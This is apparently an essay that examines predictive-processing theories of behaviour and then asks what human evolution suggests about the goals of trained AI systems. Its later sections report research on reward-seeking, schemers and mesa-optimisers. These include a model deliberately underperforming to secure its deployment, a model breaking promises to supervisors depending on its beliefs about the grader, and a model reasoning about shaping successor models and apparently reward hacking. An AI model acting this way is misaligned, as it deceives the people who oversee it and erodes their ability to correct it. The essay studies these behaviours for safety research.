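Death is a stranger case than parenthood, because nobody has been dead and, if death ends experience, there will be no feelings to predict. The Greek philosopher Epicurus concluded that death should not concern us, since we never experience it. Most people are not persuaded, and some of their fear may come from innate reactions to things that killed our ancestors, such as falling or suffocating. Those reactions could keep someone alive even if she had no concept of death.

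Such reactions cannot explain why people buy life insurance. A mother who takes out a policy gives up money now for a payment she will never see. She may enjoy the peace of mind, but she would get the same from a worthless policy she believed in, and she would be horrified to learn that she had bought one. She wants her children to have enough to live on after she dies. She can want this, and plan for it competently, because she understands a description of a world she will not be in.

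## The dark room: organisms as minimisers of prediction error

The salt-deprived rats wanted a taste that all their experience had taught them to avoid. This is hard to explain with any theory in which animals act on what they have learned to expect. The most ambitious such theory, that organisms minimise prediction error, is also the main rival to fitness maximisation as a single explanation of behaviour.

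Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and keeps its prediction errors small. *The Problems with Prediction* describes a range of views among proponents about how much this explains. Some apply the idea only to certain kinds of perception, while the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle covers all living things. Active inference extends the idea to action. An animal can also reduce its prediction error by changing its surroundings to match its predictions.

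Much of the theory's appeal is that it seems to need no separate desires, drives or rewards. On this account, a thirsty person predicts she is drinking, and her body moves to make the prediction true.

### Surprise and free energy

In this theory, the surprise of an input *o* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the animal's model *m* gives it:

$$\text{surprise} = -\ln p(o \mid m)$$

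With natural logarithms, an input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. Surprise in this sense differs from the feeling of surprise. An elephant on stage may astonish the audience at a magic show, although such things are fairly probable there.

Animals cannot usually calculate surprise. As *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* explains, they would have to add up the probabilities of every state of the world that could have produced the input. Free energy is a substitute that they could calculate. If *q*(*s*) stands for the animal's present beliefs about the hidden causes *s* of its input, *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives free energy in two equivalent forms:

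$$F = D_{KL}\bigl[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\bigr] - \ln p(o) = D_{KL}\bigl[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\ln p(o \mid s)\bigr]$$

*D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and never negative, so the first form shows that free energy is always at least as large as surprise. The second form uses only what the animal already has, namely its earlier beliefs, its present beliefs, and the probability of the input given each cause.

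Suppose a rabbit thinks there is a 10% chance that a fox is nearby and a 90% chance that there is only wind. A fox makes the bushes rustle 90% of the time and wind 20% of the time. The probability of a rustle is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, which gives it a surprise of 1.31. When the rabbit first hears a rustle, before it updates its beliefs, its free energy is 1.46. Perception lowers this to 1.31 by raising the rabbit's estimate of the chance of a fox to one in three, the correct figure. Better beliefs cannot lower it further, but the rabbit can do so by moving somewhere silent, where its new input has a probability of 0.73 and a surprise of only 0.31.

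On this account, the brain moves a limb by predicting the signals that muscles and joints would send if the limb had already moved. Reflexes then move the limb until the real signals match the prediction. This works only if the brain keeps the prediction despite the initial error. Proponents explain how it does so in terms of precision, the confidence the brain has in a prediction or an error. The brain is slow to revise a very precise prediction, so the body has to move instead.

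### A place where nothing happens

An animal that only minimised surprise could apparently do no better than to find a dark, silent room and stay there. The mathematician David Mumford noticed in 1992 that perfect prediction resembles Nirvana, though he didn't mean this as an objection. Sun and Firestone do treat it as an objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). Humans and other animals find such rooms very boring and would leave.

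Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, so it may not give an organism that minimises prediction error a reason to leave. The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that the problem is serious, and imagines forecasting the hunger perfectly: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

Friston, Thornton and Clark gave the standard reply in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They point out that surprise depends on the animal's model as well as its input. A dark room is unsurprising only to an animal that expects to live in one, as some cave-dwelling species do. An animal that expects to be fed and warm will find it very surprising.

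Suppose an animal assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. If it stays in the dark room, it is soon hungry all the time. If it forages, it is fed 80% of the time. The table shows its average surprise in each case, and the average for an animal with the opposite expectations.

| | Stays in the room | Forages |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to be fed (0.9) | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Expects to be hungry (0.9) | 0.11 | 1.86 |

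The first animal leaves and the second stays until it starves. The reply therefore works only if the first animal's expectation of hunger is low and stays low while it sits in the dark. If that expectation carries the weight of only ten hours of experience, nine fed and one hungry, then 80 hungry hours will raise it to 81/90, or 0.9. If it carries the weight of 10,000 hours, the same 80 hours will raise it only from 0.100 to 0.107.

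This seems wrong for people, who can expect to go hungry in a famine and still look for food. The Brains Blog's *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* (2015) suggests that a person can consciously predict hunger while parts of her brain cannot help predicting that she will be fed. That is possible, but she would then have two conflicting predictions about whether she will eat. One is based on the evidence and the other makes her look for food, so they look a lot like a belief and a desire.

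### Whether predictions can replace desires

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what should change when they don't match the world. Someone who finds that a belief is false should change the belief, while someone with an unmet desire has a reason to change the world. Either kind of change can remove a prediction error. If a thirsty person predicts that she will drink, she can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is often easier.

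Klein argues that no single kind of prediction can both drive people to drink and give way when they have reason not to. To send a thirsty person to the tap, the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" has to persist however thirsty she gets. But she should drop it as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated, and people also override it when they fast or go on hunger strike. A theorist could build in exceptions for these cases, but nobody is born knowing about religious fasts, and a list completed by watching what people do would merely describe their behaviour.

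Sun and Firestone compare the theory with behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reinforcement. B. F. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement", when used this way, explained nothing. Sun and Firestone think that "people dance because they predict that they won't stay still" has the same fault. Either people make no such prediction, or the theorist will credit them with a suitable prediction whatever they do.

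In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that precision follows rules. Some predictions about the body are very precise from birth, while others gain precision through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, social expectations temporarily outweigh bodily ones. When a child who sees herself as a maths whiz finds that she isn't very good at maths, something like a goal becomes something like a belief. They add that ordinary psychology is circular too, since it explains gifts to charity by a wish to be charitable. They also insist that their theory is testable, because once a researcher specifies an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else must follow.

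The point about circularity is fair against anyone who invents a new desire to explain every act. The claim that the theory is testable is weaker, because it depends heavily on the initial expectations attributed to the animal. The theory can fail only if researchers write these down before observing the animal, rather than inferring them from what it does.

In a rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily need. They argue that people would still want to leave, and that calling a prediction "optimistic" already assumes that the person wants what it predicts. A defender could reply, without mentioning wants, that selection or learning determines which predictions are stubborn.

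Pessimistic predictions are a harder problem. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to watch her. If predictions cause people to fulfil them, this one should make her drink more. A defender could say that her prediction is not precise enough to drive action. But separating predictions that drive action from those that only inform people restates the old distinction between desires and beliefs.

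Research on decisions raises a similar difficulty. *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney et al., 2023) gives the example of a student who thinks she will probably fail an exam but studies in case she passes. In routine cancer screening, most people don't have cancer, yet doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. Their choice reflects how bad a missed cancer would be, which its probability doesn't measure.

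### Expected free energy

Newer versions of active inference score plans by the free energy that the agent expects to result from them. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, divide the score of a plan π into two parts:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\bigl[\,P(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(s)\,\bigr]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(s \mid \pi)}\bigl[\,H[P(o \mid s)]\,\bigr]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

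Risk is the distance between the states the agent predicts if it follows the plan, *P*(*s* | π), and the states it prefers, *P*(*s*). Ambiguity is the uncertainty, *H*, that would remain about its observations even if it knew the true state. An agent that dislikes ambiguity looks for lost keys under the streetlight, where it can see whether they are there. The agent is more likely to choose a plan with a lower score.

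If the animal that prefers to be fed with probability 0.9 can always tell whether it is hungry, ambiguity is zero. Staying in the room makes hunger certain, so the risk is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Foraging keeps the animal fed 80% of the time, so the risk is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04. If the animal chooses each option with probability proportional to *e*⁻ᴳ, it forages about 91% of the time.

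Only the preference for being fed drives the animal out here, because in total darkness it sees black whatever is around it, so its observations are certain and there is no ambiguity to escape. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues instead use a version of the score that rewards information. If food is equally likely to be in either of two places, looking to see which one gains the animal ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of information, while another hour in the dark gains it none. An agent that wants to avoid surprise in the long run therefore has to explore now, even if that temporarily increases its prediction error.

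This explains exploration well, but not everything people leave dark rooms to do. Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song, and terminally ill patients who finally take an exciting trip. Neither group has much to gain in future predictions. Sun and Firestone also ask how long the long run is, since the behaviour that minimises prediction error could differ over a day, a lifetime and the history of a species. Seth and colleagues accept that their approach may not explain poetry and rollercoasters in detail, and call the free-energy principle "a framework, not a testable hypothesis".

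Expected free energy also changes the theory more than its proponents usually admit. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum point out that these models store preferred outcomes separately from beliefs about the world. In their example, an agent prefers to see red but finds only blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Its preferences guide its choices and don't change to fit the evidence, so they are desires, even if the theory doesn't call them that. Junker and colleagues conclude that proponents can have a theory with only one kind of mental state or a complete theory of action, but not both. That seems right, at least for the models built so far.

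### Where the expectation comes from

An animal might learn its preferences by noting what usually happens to it. Noor Sajid and colleagues built simulated agents that did this. Junker and colleagues illustrate the problem with someone who orders at random in an Italian restaurant and happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. She would conclude that she likes spaghetti and eat it for the rest of her life. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal came to prefer the obstacles.

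Frequency is even less help when the animal has never been in the state before. The rats newly short of sodium must have inherited any expectation that salt would be good. Proponents agree that natural selection supplies such expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar as examples of innate prior beliefs.

However, selection would not supply accurate expectations. Suppose an animal's ancestors were hungry half the time. An animal that inherited accurate expectations would give hunger and being fed a probability of 0.5 each. Both states would have the same surprise, 0.69, so it would have no reason to eat. A relative born expecting to be fed 90% of the time would look for food and leave more offspring. Selection therefore sets the expectation according to its effects on reproduction, just as it would set an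 innate reward. Calling it an "expectation" adds little and could mislead, because selection can make an animal expect something that has rarely happened.

Reproduction causes a further problem. Friston says in the dialogue that the longer an organism keeps its free energy low, the longer it exists. But Klein points out that existing is different from being well adapted, because adaptation requires organisms to reproduce, and the free-energy principle explains very little about reproduction. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. It would live longer if it stayed at sea. A theorist can model the salmon as strongly expecting to spawn, but the reason to choose that expectation comes from the theory of natural selection.

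*Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018) tries to close this gap by describing natural selection as a process that minimises free energy. This would be a real advance, rather than just a new name for selection, if it led to results like Hamilton's sex-ratio formula, which researchers can use to predict the share of sons among fig wasps' offspring before opening a fig.

### Neurons that play Pong

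*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment based on the theory that used neurons in a dish, which have no body to feed. The researchers grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. The chips connected the neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

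Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by which of them fired and how fast. Activity in some other parts of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same predictable burst for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues predicted that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, the cultures would start to hit the ball more often.

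The cultures improved with play. Over 239 sessions with 20 cultures, the average rally was longer in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. Rallies did not lengthen on chips without cells, in simulated players driven by random noise, or in cultures that controlled the paddle but received no information about the game. The human cultures began significantly worse than the chips without cells, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start, but by the end both kinds of culture outperformed every control. Further experiments indicated that the feedback mattered. The sample is small, because there were only 20 cultures and sessions with the same culture are not independent tests.

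The theory deserves credit for this result. Most people who design rewards would not have thought to use random noise as a punishment, and Kagan and colleagues specified it in advance. It is also hard to see what else could act as a reward for a dish of neurons, since it lacks the hypothalamus and taste buds that the rats' response to salt depended on.

A reward-based model would still fit the lengthening rallies if it scored the random stimulation as bad, because a learner that avoids bad scores would hit the ball more often. The feedback after hits and misses also differed in more than predictability, because the stimulation after a miss lasted 40 times as long. Perhaps a long disturbance breaks up whatever pattern of activity came before it, so that patterns leading to hits survive. Researchers could separate these explanations by following misses with four seconds of perfectly regular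 stimulation. If the cultures learned just as well, avoiding unpredictability would not explain their learning.

Other scientists objected more to the description than to the data. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) discusses the widespread negative reaction among researchers. Kagan and colleagues had used "sentience" to mean being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a far weaker sense than the ordinary one. One expert, commenting for the Science Media Centre (2022), described the cultures' behaviour as simple circuit responses. Even if the cultures do minimise prediction error, the experiment doesn't show that a whole animal does nothing else. In the simulated worlds with evolved rewards, an aversion to prediction error helped agents avoid a dark passage, but agents looking for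 worms did far better with a taste for novelty.

### Prediction or redescription

Da Costa and colleagues show that active inference, given the right predictions and preferences, can reproduce the behaviour of any reward-seeking agent that meets its assumptions. They present this as a strength because it lets researchers compare different models in one language. It also means that an animal's choices will not usually show whether it seeks reward or minimises free energy, unless something else fixes its preferences.

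Once the preferred probabilities and rewards are fixed, minimising risk and maximising reward can lead to different behaviour. An agent that minimises risk tries to match its preferred probabilities. If it prefers to be fed with probability 0.9, its risk is zero when it is fed 90% of the time and 0.11 when it is always fed, so it would rather go hungry sometimes. An agent that gets more reward for being fed than for being hungry would want to be fed all the time. Few animals seem likely to behave like the first agent. But a modeller who saw an animal eat at every opportunity could raise the preferred probability to 0.999, and the difference would almost disappear.

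Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 dialogue, makes the same complaint using four imaginary camera robots at a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and another does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern it finds predictable. The last recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that selection would keep only the robot with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher, Andy Clark, then asks which of the many species in a wood is best for that wood, but does not get a very clear answer.

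*Testable or bust* (Miłkowski and Litwin, 2022) concludes that predictive processing is a universal modelling tool that can be adjusted without limit, rather than a unifying theory. This is too harsh on some of the narrower models. Seth and colleagues point to specific predictions about eye movements, and the Pong experiment could have failed. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) accepts that local models succeed in motor control and early vision, but warns that describing a phenomenon mathematically does not show what mechanism produces it. The usual version of the theory does make a claim about mechanism, which is that signals passed up through the brain carry only prediction errors. Recordings from neurons could refute this even if the theory fitted all behaviour.

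Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the broad principle contains a tautology, and compare it to the one in natural selection, that organisms are here because they are fit, and fit because they are here. The comparison is apt, but biologists have other ways to find out what makes an organism fit. They can count a wasp's daughters or a bird's surviving chicks, and work out which behaviour would produce more of them before they see what the animal does. A researcher can't count what an animal expects in the same way. She can infer it from the animal's behaviour, which makes the explanation circular, or from what would have helped its ancestors reproduce, which brings back the past-cause reading of fitness.

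## What human evolution says about the goals of trained AI systems

The developers of an AI system know what they trained it to do, because they chose the rule that scored it. But that rule doesn't settle what the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything. Several researchers have taken human evolution as a warning about this, because selection favoured people who left descendants, and people ended up wanting other things.

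### The argument from evolution

The argument goes roughly like this.

1. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on the most genes.
2. It produced people, who can imagine outcomes and plan for them.
3. The outcomes people plan for are proxies for fitness, such as good food, status and a few children to love.
4. In new surroundings, people go on pursuing these proxies skilfully even when it costs them descendants, as small families show.
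5. Developers train AI systems by a process that resembles selection, in which whatever improves a score stays.
6. So a capable system may come to pursue proxies for its score, and may keep pursuing them when they no longer lead to what its developers wanted.

The claim about selection is only approximately true, because selection need not maximise any single quantity. The claims about people are well supported. Most of the dispute is over whether training resembles selection closely enough to support conclusions about the goals of AI systems.

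Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced much of the argument's vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible versions of a system. If it finds a version that does its own searching, Hubinger and colleagues call that system a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

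Their terms correspond closely to the three readings of fitness. What training selected a system for is a past cause. The behavioural objective, which the system's behaviour appears to serve, is an as-if goal. The mesa-objective is a motive, because the system uses it to choose.

In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward, so the rewards cannot favour either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may go to a red object instead of a door.

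AI systems have made similar mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. These cases are more direct evidence than evolution is that training can instil the wrong proxy, though neither system was a sophisticated planner.

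Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. An existence proof is enough to conclude that a system *may* end up with a different goal, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay replying to them, they think that methods of giving AI systems the right goals are doomed if those methods rely on gradient descent, the usual training method. Their main argument is that people use condoms even though selection optimised them for reproduction.

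That conclusion needs a reason to think the human case is typical. The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, gives part of one. It argues that a system can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, so it could also learn to imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. This is a good reason not to infer kindness from kind words, but it doesn't show that training on human writing will fail to produce anything like kindness.

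### How gradient training works

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training measures how bad the outputs are with a loss *L*, then changes all the weights θ slightly in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇*L* records how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight, and η sets the size of the step.

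A network with a single weight *w* multiplies its input by *w*. If *w* is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the network outputs 2 and its squared error is 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a small increase in *w* reduces the error. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76.

Developers usually start by training a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's attempts at tasks.

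Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that selection resembles gradient descent under certain assumptions, because the expected change in a trait follows the slope of fitness. Selection finds that slope through the survival and death of variants, whereas backpropagation calculates a slope for every weight at once. The two processes still differ in ways that could affect goals.

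| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common each gene is, while every brain has to learn afresh | The weights that produce the system's behaviour |
| How often | Once a generation, or about 10,000 times in 250,000 years | After each batch of examples, often many thousands of times in a few months |
| Feedback | The offspring that result from a whole life | A score for each predicted word or each attempt at a task |
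| Inspection | None | Developers can copy the system, test it and examine its weights |

Feedback on every word gives training far more information than a count of offspring gives natural selection. Reinforcement learning loses some of this advantage. A model may take thousands of steps to write a program and then receive a single pass-or-fail grade, which doesn't show which steps were good or whether the model cheated.

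Developers can read every weight in a model but don't know what most of them do, so inspecting the weights is of limited help. But they can put a copy of the model in an unusual situation and train the model further if it behaves badly. Natural selection, by contrast, can correct a fault only after some organism has had fewer offspring because of it.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares AI training to the work of a breeder. This seems a better comparison than wild evolution, since a breeder chooses what to reward and can change course. But selection can still produce drives that differ from the breeder's purpose. Breeders selected border collies for herding sheep, and some of the dogs also try to herd children and cars. The dogs acquired a drive to chase and gather moving things, not an interest in the farmer's income. The farmer can at least see this and keep the dog away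 from the road.

### Reward without a desire for reward

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward need not be what a trained system wants. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model can consistently act in ways that earn reward without reasoning about reward or having any internal representation of it. A simple update rule for reinforcement learning shows how:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,R\,\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

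Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward that followed. The reward determines how much the weights change. It is a number in the training program, and the model may never receive it as an input.

Suppose a model with one weight is initially equally likely to choose A or B, and only A earns a reward, which is 1. With a learning rate of η = 1, choosing A once raises its probability from 50% to 62%, and choosing A again raises the probability to 71%. The model need not contain any representation of reward for this to happen.

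A model that doesn't care about its score has not necessarily failed, because developers don't usually want it to care. They want it to write working programs or give honest advice, and they use the score as a proxy for that. In the mazes, an agent that wanted to reach doors and cared nothing for reward would be what they hoped for. So the fact that people don't want fitness is not, by itself, a reason to expect trained systems to go wrong.

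Defenders of the argument from evolution can accept all of this. Even a model that doesn't pursue reward could pursue red things instead of doors, and nothing in its training would have corrected it. Turner's argument also doesn't rule out that some models come to pursue reward.

### Whether the analogy compares the wrong processes

Pope (2023) disputes the comparison between human evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He addresses a forecast about abilities rather than goals. A "sharp left turn" would occur if something inside an AI system began to improve much faster than training could improve it, as human technology outpaced human evolution.

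Pope argues that human brains did billions of times more optimising than natural selection did, but what they learned was lost when people died. Progress accelerated once people could pass substantial knowledge to their successors. AI developers can't get a similar speed-up this way, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns.

His point about mechanisms also matters for goals. An answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, suggests that evolution resembles tuning the settings of a learning system, while a person's learning resembles training on data. Genes build a brain with some innate reactions and a way of learning, and a person's desires develop from these over decades rather than being directly specified by genes. On this view, training an AI system is more like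 a childhood than evolution, and a training score is more like the brain's reward signals than a count of offspring.

The comparison with childhood is somewhat more encouraging. Many people grow up to value honesty for its own sake, and most have no wish to take heroin, however rewarding it might be. But some children learn to behave well only when an adult is watching.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence, since by that standard almost any comparison with the past would be worthless. This seems right. Unlike the forecast about abilities, the argument about goals needs only one clear case in which an optimising process produced a planner with different goals. However, the differences Pope describes between evolution and AI training make that case a poor guide to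 how often the same thing will happen in AI training.

### Eight billion people

Another reply is that evolution succeeded. There are more than eight billion people, so whatever people want, their desires seem to have served their genes very well.

Population size is a poor measure of this success. Selection favours genes that do better than their rivals, even when the population is shrinking. Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that much of the population growth came from farming and public health.

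The timing of the mismatch between human desires and fitness is more worrying for AI developers. Those desires led to plenty of children while people had few ways to satisfy them without having children. Someone who judged the desires by their results in 1800 would have concluded that they tracked fitness well. An AI system could likewise behave as its developers wish until it gains new options.

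Still, the reply is right that goals can differ by degrees. Most people want children, but not as many as possible. A system whose goals differed from its developers' wishes to a similar extent might be useful in many settings, though perhaps not where it had the power to act against those wishes.

### Models that understand their training

People's ancestors could not know about fitness, but language models learn about graders, rewards and AI training from text, often before reinforcement learning begins. A tendency to work out what the grader will reward can therefore affect a model's actions, and training can strengthen that tendency.

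A tendency to aim for high grades would be useful on many different tasks, whereas a liking for a particular kind of answer helps only where graders favour that answer. A model that understands its grader well has less need of proxy goals, like the well-informed animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's theory.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have proposed a behavioural selection model for predicting AI motives. Using it means working out which patterns of thinking would cause the actions in training that do most to preserve those patterns in the finished AI. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes several possibilities.

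| Type | What it pursues |
|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in the finished model, or something close to it such as reward, for its own sake |
| Schemer | Influence in the finished model, as a way to gain power for some other long-term goal |
| Kludge | A collection of proxies that earned high scores in training |

In these terms, most people are kludges. A man who donated sperm as often as possible to maximise the number of his descendants would be a fitness-seeker, and a king who wanted heirs only so that they would defend his religion would be a schemer.

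The same actions score best in training whatever the motive behind them, so ideal examples of all three types would behave identically during training, but they would differ afterwards. A kludge that had learned to flatter users and write programs that pass only the visible tests would probably keep doing so, but it would be unlikely to pursue a high score with a new strategy. A capable fitness-seeker might try one, and a schemer could use its position to take power from people.

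This approach makes an assumption similar to the phenotypic gambit, that training will come close to whatever pattern scores best. Its follow-up also acknowledges that it omits the effect of a model's reflection, which could be the main influence on the model's motives. Culture explains much of what people want, and may also come to matter for AI systems as they communicate and remember more.

### Reasoning about graders

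Researchers have found models reasoning about their scores without being prompted. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and looked for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario.

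Metagaming increased during reinforcement learning, even in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. In tests of the model's conduct, the share of samples mentioning that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no tasks of that kind. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

These are observations of what the model wrote and did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya often could not tell from the model's reasoning why it had chosen an action. In one test, the model reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misconduct showed no significant net change.

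In a question-answering test that bears on persistence, the model learned that scoring too well would prevent its deployment. The version at the end of this stage of training deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples, and the finished o3 did so in 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for the model's deployment or abilities were at least part of the reason. The underperformance could reflect a goal of being deployed, but the model could also be acting out a familiar story about an AI system under threat.

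### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

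| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shifted in the opposite direction. The late version's honesty evidently depended heavily on what it believed would earn a good score. Like the salt-deprived rats, it changed its behaviour without a new reward, which is hard to explain if past rewards had only given it fixed habits.

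The pattern also appeared in harmless choices, such as how to write a loop in a program. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or the leadership, but its preferences between other authorities changed relatively little. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a similar result in a test where the model could falsify records.

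To check the method, the team trained other models to please a known authority, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified that authority. It also detected a much stronger preference for the grader in a model that Redwood Research had trained in reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend).

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue scores, but it comes from versions of o3 without safety training, so the finished model may behave differently. The definition of reward-seeking also deliberately covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake (fitness-seekers) and models that seek approval to protect some other goal (schemers), so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

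### GLM-5.3's reasoning about future models

While reading transcripts of routine tests for Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later models. For example, it reasoned that if it acted badly, training could reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) calls this update-aware reasoning. They had not tried to elicit it, and it occurred in tasks that did not mention training.

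Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

The transcripts show that GLM-5.3 can reason unprompted about how its behaviour might affect its successors. It would need this ability to protect a goal by influencing them, but the ability isn't enough to show that it has a lasting goal of preserving its values. A model trained to behave responsibly might mention the effects on its successors as one more reason to behave well, or it might be repeating ideas from the many published discussions of AI training.

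GLM-5.3's behaviour in another test is just as hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the security company Irregular told the model not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interpreted this as reward hacking. But in tests that allowed memorised code, it had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, so the model may just have continued with its usual method.

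Researchers could adapt the experiment with fictional documents to separate these explanations. One copy of a model would learn that developers use its outputs on a task to train future models, and another copy would learn that developers discard its outputs. Both would learn that a grader scores the task in the same way.

| Motive | Effect of changing what the grader rewards | Effect of discarding the outputs |
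|---|---|---|
| A high score on the present task | Large | Little or none |
| Preserving its goals in future models | Depends on whether the score affects training | Large |
| Habits that earned good scores in the past | Little or none | Little or none |

If GLM-5.3 behaved the same whether or not its outputs could shape a later model, its remarks about future training would probably not reflect a goal of preserving anything.
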